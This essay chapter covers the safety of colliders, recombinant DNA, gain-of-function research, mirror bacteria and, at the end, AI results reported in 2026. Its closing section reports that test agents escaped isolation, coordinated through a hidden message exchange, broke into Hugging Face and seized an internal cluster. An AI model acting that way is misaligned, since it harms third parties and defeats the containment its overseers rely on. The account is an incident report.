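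A strangelet disaster at RHIC would require several unlikely things to be true at once. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who listed them. Strangelets must exist, which is conceivable, and form fairly stable lumps, which is unlikely. They must be negatively charged, although theory strongly favours positive charge, and RHIC must be able to make them, which Glashow and Wilson thought exceedingly unlikely. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it had entered.

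The reviewers found these theoretical objections sufficient, but they also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei with more energy than RHIC can provide, and they have been hitting the Moon, stars and one another for billions of years. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, calculates that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. For the vacuum disaster, it cites an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now. RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing 2 × 10¹¹ by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster.

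The lunar argument does not fully apply to colliders. When a cosmic ray strikes the stationary Moon, anything it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up in its next collision. In a collider, the two nuclei meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. Since RHIC was to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the upper limit for the machine is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

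Jaffe and colleagues point out a gap in that argument too: a strangelet might decay too soon to reach a star but last long enough to cause a catastrophe in a laboratory. They mention this without alarm because they regard the cosmic-ray evidence as secondary to the theoretical case.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argue that cosmic rays have long produced collisions at higher energies than the LHC can reach, and that the survival of stars and other bodies shows that such collisions are harmless. They add that results from RHIC make strangelets at the LHC even less likely. The public worried mainly about microscopic black holes, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues expected to evaporate before reaching the detector walls.

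Colliders are not runaway technologies in any of the three senses, because each stays in one place and its owner can leave it switched off. The open question was how much assurance of safety to require before running one.

### How many deaths a small probability allows

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent noticed that this does not follow, because a limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over 500 million years. The limit is therefore compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during the run.

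His main criticism concerns the ten years for which RHIC was actually due to operate. The limit for that period is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, which sounds negligible. The world had about 6 billion people, and

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

The limit therefore guarantees only that expected deaths are no more than 120. Kent argued that a risk of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, and he thought it clear that no government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

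The Brookhaven reviewers had drawn their own limits from the Moon, and their most cautious assumptions gave a weaker limit. In the first version of their review it was 10⁻⁴ for the ten years, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They later revised it to 10⁻⁵, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the phrase and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then already approved the experiments, based partly on the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

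Alvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He would be right if Kent had offered the result, 120, as a forecast, but Kent said explicitly that a limit is not an estimate and that the real risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. Kent argued that anyone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were as high as the limit.

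Kent then compared the limit with ordinary safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of events that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, two million times stricter than the one Dar and colleagues had derived, even without counting future generations. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, around 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for saying that many more die of natural causes.

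He acknowledged that his comparison leaves out the benefits of the research, including a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. Those benefits could make a risk worth taking, but they would not make it negligible, which is what the physicists had claimed it was. He wanted institutions to agree on acceptable risk limits before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

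Kent took the limits at face value. Ord and colleagues asked how far anyone can rely on the calculations behind them. A safety report, they argued, gives the probability of disaster on the condition that its own reasoning is right. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

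The report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose it is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the argument looks very solid, with one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The two terms are

- 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 0.000000001, if the argument is sound
- 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 0.000001, if it is flawed.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A smaller published figure would therefore barely lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula with the same two guesses still gives one in a million.

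The correction matters only for very small probabilities. Some researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent, and adding one in a million to that estimate makes almost no difference.

The chance of a serious flaw is hard to estimate, but one in a thousand seems reasonable and may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible failures into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory, far too low because nobody knew about radioactive heating. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one program used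 imperial units and another expected metric ones. The supernova argument for RHIC has around 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

The other unknown, P(X given not-A), is much harder to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it bold to assume a figure that low without an argument, and they concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the risk.

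Many physicists would answer that 0.15 percent is absurdly high. A flaw in an argument for safety is not itself evidence of danger, just as a mistake in a proof that a bridge will hold does not weaken the bridge. Kent said in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that he wanted to test how robust the cosmic-ray arguments were, and that he was not claiming the risk was too large. Jaffe and colleagues observed that the assumptions needed to defeat those arguments would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely at RHIC. If the cosmic-ray argument fails, the theoretical objections to strangelets remain, and P(X given not-A) might be 10⁻¹² or less.

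This reply is correct and fits the formula. It shifts the dispute to the value of P(X given not-A), where a low figure needs its own justification. That justification must also hold up despite whatever error made the first argument fail. If a physicist has misunderstood how quarks behave, the supernova calculation and the theoretical case may both be wrong for the same reason. A low figure is easier to justify when nobody can describe how a disaster would happen. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the tiny risks cancel out. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had described specific ways in which one could destroy the Earth.

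The best remedy for a possible flaw in a safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Early papers on black holes at the LHC assumed that they would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano added further arguments. They first noted that several theories predict rapid evaporation. If black holes were stable after all, they would probably also keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and any damage they could do would already have happened. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one part does not invalidate the others, provided they do not share an assumption. Ord and colleagues recommended going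 further by having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to demonstrate a danger, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work.

### Survival as evidence

Surviving an experiment is weak evidence that it was safe when the suspected risk is small, so the Trinity test and years of running colliders have not settled these questions. Someone who thought Trinity carried no risk and someone who put the risk at three in a million would both have expected to survive it. Repeated tests add little evidence. Baum counts 2,054 nuclear tests since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even if each had carried a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving them all would have been over 99 percent.

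Risks that could kill everyone are also harder to estimate from past outcomes. Even if the Trinity test had had a one in two chance of igniting the atmosphere, everyone alive to discuss it would have seen it end well, because the other outcome would have left no survivors. We therefore can't learn from such failures the way engineers learn from bridges that fall.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, raised an objection to the Brookhaven review. Even if cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, people would find themselves on a planet that had escaped. The objection applies especially to the vacuum limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. A change in the vacuum would arrive at the speed of light and leave no witnesses, so the fact that nobody has seen one is very weak evidence that such changes are rare. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, because astronomers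 would have lived to see them explode. RHIC had been running for five years when the paper was published in 2005.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed using the age of the Earth to estimate how often such catastrophes occur. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before a catastrophe could reach them. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that catastrophes are rare. On this basis, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that their reasoning contained a fundamental error and that the limit did not follow from their assumptions.

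For the atmosphere, at least, we have better evidence of safety than the fact that we survived. Weaver and Wood calculated the conditions needed to ignite the oceans and how far any bomb falls short of them. Weapons designers also learned that a large fusion reaction is hard to start, even with concentrated fuel in a device built for the purpose.

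## Genetic engineering: a field that paused itself

When biologists began combining genes from different species in the early 1970s, they had no theory from which to calculate the risk of an accident, unlike the physicists who had worried about igniting the atmosphere. They therefore agreed to postpone the experiments that worried them most. People who want to restrain other technologies often cite this pause as a model. Biologists have since faced similar decisions about enhanced viruses and mirror bacteria, which makes it easier to judge when the model works.

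### The moratorium of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to join its DNA to DNA from other sources and put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The plan alarmed some biologists who heard about it at a meeting in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in June 1971. If the bacteria escaped, they might carry tumour genes from one person to another. Berg's team then made the hybrid molecule, an early example of recombinant DNA (DNA assembled from different organisms), but he put off placing it in bacteria.

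In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that *E. coli* would take up recombinant DNA and copy it as the cells multiplied. Their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that the biochemists doing most of these experiments had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg later wrote that researchers universally observed it.

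Some scientists had already complained that caution would slow research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He said that anyone who believed in that mission should "accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

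### What the Asilomar conference decided

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, physicians and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They could not measure the danger without doing some of the experiments they had put off. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who said that the analysis of benefits and hazards was locked up in "concentric circles of ignorance".

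The scientists at Asilomar decided that research should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, and that the barriers should be adjusted as researchers learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers, such as filters and airlocks, keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological barriers are bacteria and carrier molecules so fragile that they cannot survive or spread outside it. The organizers thought fragile strains could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but told researchers to test the strains rigorously before relying on them.

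They sorted experiments into four levels:

| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful or harder to treat | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
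| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, even at the highest level. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, working with toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

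Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". Little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and even less about how foreign DNA would affect their survival. The organizers therefore called for research on both questions and thought many hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

### Relaxation, insulin and the missing disasters

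In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that molecular biologists in Europe left each country free to choose between the American and British rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

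The evidence soon favoured looser rules. In experiments published in 1979, researchers tested something close to the accident that Berg's critics had feared. They gave mice live *E. coli* carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, and the mice did not become infected. NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially that year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

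Insulin was the first medicine made with the new methods. People with diabetes had relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, which differs slightly from the human hormone and causes allergic reactions in some patients. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in *E. coli*. The United States approved it in 1982, and the drug company Eli Lilly manufactured it. Engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin, as well as vaccines, growth hormone and industrial enzymes.

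Nobody has confirmed an epidemic caused by the kind of experiment that Berg postponed. The precautions may be part of the reason, but there were still no confirmed epidemics after NIH relaxed them, which suggests that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The absence of a disaster is better evidence of safety here than it was after the Trinity test, because laboratories have run an enormous number of these experiments and an ordinary outbreak would have left plenty of people to investigate it. It is weaker evidence about experiments that start with a dangerous pathogen, because researchers have done far fewer of them.

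NIH still uses a revised version of the guidelines it introduced in 1976. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards but cuts the paperwork for low-risk research.

### Making viruses more transmissible

By 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, had deliberately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spreads from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. None of Fouchier's ferrets died after catching the altered virus through the air, so it may have been less deadly than reported.

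Virologists call this gain-of-function research. Its defenders say it can show which mutations to look for in wild birds and help with preparing vaccines. Critics answer that wild viruses may acquire the same abilities through different mutations, and that safer experiments can answer many of the same questions. They fear an accidental escape, which would be a side effect of the research, and the misuse of published results to make a weapon.

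A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details of both studies, then changed its mind, and the full papers appeared in 2012. In January of that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they later extended to about a year. They resumed work after several governments had reviewed their rules.

The two sides disagreed about the odds of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past infections among laboratory workers to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier argued that the average record did not apply to his laboratory because it took extra precautions, and calculated that its work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

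The formula of Ord and colleagues applies to Fouchier's figure, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that his assumptions are badly wrong, and that in that case the lower estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, 10⁻⁴ a year, is correct. The total is then about

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷,

or one in 10 million a year. This is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, though still far below his critics' estimate. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would bring the expected toll to one death per laboratory per year.

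Many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident started the 1977 flu pandemic, because the virus was nearly identical to strains from about 25 years earlier. In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review such projects one by one.

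The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute because investigators still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research abroad and a suspension at home until a new policy was ready. According to the University of Maine's summary of the resulting NIH notice, the agency terminated projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

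The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or seriously risks any of seven outcomes, if the result could do significant harm to society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, making vaccines against it less effective and recreating an extinct agent. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, concludes that the ban covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. He writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such work.

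An independent board reviews borderline projects and must establish that they do not meet the definition of dangerous research. Researchers who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that such broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The concern is reasonable, because studying how a microbe becomes resistant to a drug can require making a resistant one. The US government says reviewers should weigh benefits to medicine against possible harm, but much will depend on how strictly the board reads the definition.

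The policy also has a large gap, since it does not prohibit privately funded work at companies that take no federal research money, although the government encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight. The law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out in November that stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. Purely computational design of new biological agents also remains legal, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that projects flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

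### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules. These could become useful drugs, because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down and the immune system tends to ignore them. A mirror bacterium might produce such molecules in bulk and much more cheaply.

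In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The scientists thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need major investment.

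The same property that makes the molecules useful could make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune defences recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules and cut them up with enzymes that fit those shapes. They might miss a mirror bacterium or fail to destroy it, so one that entered through a wound could multiply in the blood. Plants and animals would be vulnerable for the same reason. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, which might therefore spread through soil and water with few natural enemies. The worst case is a global and possibly existential catastrophe, in which the bacteria kill people, crops and wild species in too many places at once for any government to contain the damage.

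One reason to doubt the worst case is that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, since much of the food available to ordinary bacteria has the wrong handedness for it. The 38 scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness and that a sufficiently robust strain could live on them. Another reason is that mirror bacteria might struggle to attach to human cells, a step many infections depend on. No experiment can safely settle the matter, since the most direct test would be to build a mirror bacterium.

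The warning has persuaded many specialists. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from a 2025 remark by John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, who said that almost everyone agreed. But Ireland adds that prevention is proving difficult, partly because it is hard to decide which research to allow. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell, would be very useful for making mirror drugs, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. The Straits Times recommends global rules, screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on work aimed at mirror life, while still allowing mirror molecules.

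In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The US ban of 2026 went further, with a footnote that adds mirror organisms to the research federal agencies may not fund. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026 and that the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from building a mirror organism. None of these measures is a binding worldwide ban.

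### Two readings of Asilomar

The scientists with the most to gain from recombinant DNA were among the first to call for restraint, and their colleagues followed without any threat of punishment. But they put off only some experiments, for about seven months, and then agreed at Asilomar that most of the work should proceed, so the episode is limited evidence that scientists can stop a promising technology. The flu researchers also resumed their work after a pause. Mirror bacteria are a better example, since some biologists have given up a goal they once valued. That sacrifice is fairly small so far, because success was at least a decade away and they can still make mirror molecules chemically.

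On a more sceptical reading, the 1974 pause held because it was short, demanded little and involved only a small community of publicly funded scientists. Those who broke it risked their reputations and their next grants, while those who waited lost a few months. Black's complaint shows that caution did have some downside. Stanford showed commercial interest by applying for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but no company yet had a product to delay or investors to satisfy.

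If the optimists are right, a credible warning from leading researchers should hold companies back in a commercial race, even when waiting is expensive and a rival might not wait. If the sceptics are right, companies will accept cheap precautions, look for ways around costly ones and keep going unless somebody with power over all of them makes them stop. A pause would also become harder to maintain the longer it lasted.

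The race to make insulin in the late 1970s is the closest test. A Harvard team took its experiments with human genes to a high-containment laboratory in England because the American rules were demanding. Genentech built its insulin genes from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules on DNA taken from human cells. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers copied the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but a Senate committee later questioned them about it. The NIH guidelines did not legally bind companies, but most said they would follow them.

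This fits the sceptical reading better. The precautions survived competition but came under pressure from it, and no team dropped out because of the risk. The test is imperfect because the leading scientists had by then moved from asking for a halt to asking for containment. A pause in frontier AI would require more of companies than the insulin rules did.

Having power over every competitor does not guarantee restraint either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that nation states organized the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. Berg's colleagues were easier to trust because they made their careers by publishing, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the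 results or admit how they got them. A company that protects its work as a trade secret can profit from an experiment without publishing it.

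## AI systems in 2026: measured benefits, unauthorized actions and speed

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, keep much of their work secret. But in 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported scientific results from their models and admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Many of the systems involved were AI agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only producing text. Outsiders could check the benefits most thoroughly in mathematics, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on how it was found.

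### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the hypothesis implies the true count differs from this estimate as little as possible. The hypothesis states that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part ½.

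Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody has to trust Claude to trust the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that AI models are statistical, whereas Lean's checker applies the rules of logic literally. But the checker confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains, so somebody must make sure that this statement is the real problem. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

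1. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matches the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A false proof would have to get past all of these checkers. Ord and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for collider safety, which was to add a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first.

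Checks on OpenAI's results have been less complete. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, under the equations engineers use for liquids and gases, smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company released the proof as a written paper and as Lean code. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a team that compared the two, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the code does not faithfully translate the paper. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper claims more than the code proves. A successful check of the code therefore does not guarantee that the paper is right. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

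In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Within a day it withdrew three for errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A wrong sign had undermined a central argument on which two other manuscripts depended. OpenAI revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

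About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says he expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without that list, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the model's success rate.

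Mathematicians want a proof to show both that a statement is true and why. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a certified proof immediately establishes them too. The new ideas that might help with other problems have yet to be extracted from the code. Alpöge has admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's view that no human fully understands the proof.

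The practical benefit may also be small. In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a firm mathematical basis. The committee checked that the Lean code matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but said it was unlikely to change how physicists work.

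### Biology and programming

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, and confirming a finding can take years of experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent flagged an odd enzyme whose gene sits beside a repeating pattern of DNA.

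The search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude identified the new family by examining the DNA directly, and that the repeats are active when the virus carrying them infects a bacterium. CRISPR, the basis of today's gene editing, also first attracted attention as an unusual repeat. But the researchers do not know what the new system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

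Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says it knew of no published description of the system, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

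OpenAI faced a similar complaint over Navier–Stokes from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on the same problem. It too denied using their work. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written by the editors of a medical journal, cites both disputes as signs that researchers are uneasy about the confidentiality of what they share with AI tools. Only the companies can inspect their training data, so outsiders cannot settle either complaint. If Mestre is right, the enzyme is poor evidence that Claude can make discoveries on its own, but it would still be evidence that agents can search an enormous database quickly, which is useful in itself.

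Anthropic's next biological result involved more laboratory work. Human cells contain thousands of vaults, hollow protein particles whose purpose is unknown. Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. When the researchers put candidate genes into *E. coli*, they could purify the proteins from 15 of them, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas, who found the search results unsurprising and considered the experiments the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

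Companies use AI most heavily in programming, where the evidence comes from ordinary work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases probably rose less than coding because people still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. If those stages take as long as before, faster coding mostly creates a backlog. A 30 percent rise in releases is still a large benefit if the releases are as good as before, but the download figures give some reason to doubt that people found the extra software useful.

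The first premise therefore holds for AI, though most of the evidence is still about what the models can do. Frontier AI has not yet produced a medical benefit comparable to insulin from engineered bacteria.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a vulnerable program and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof of success. OpenAI had lowered the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It had also tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

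Both kinds of isolation failed. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that took part in the unauthorized exchange, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. That proportion applies only to agents that had found the exchange, many of which had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and not to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

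OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to that company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later.

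Nobody at OpenAI intended any of this, so it was a side effect by the definition used for the older technologies, although to Hugging Face it looked just like misuse. The harm was small compared with that of leaded petrol, but unlike leaded petrol, the AI searched for ways around the measures meant to contain it.

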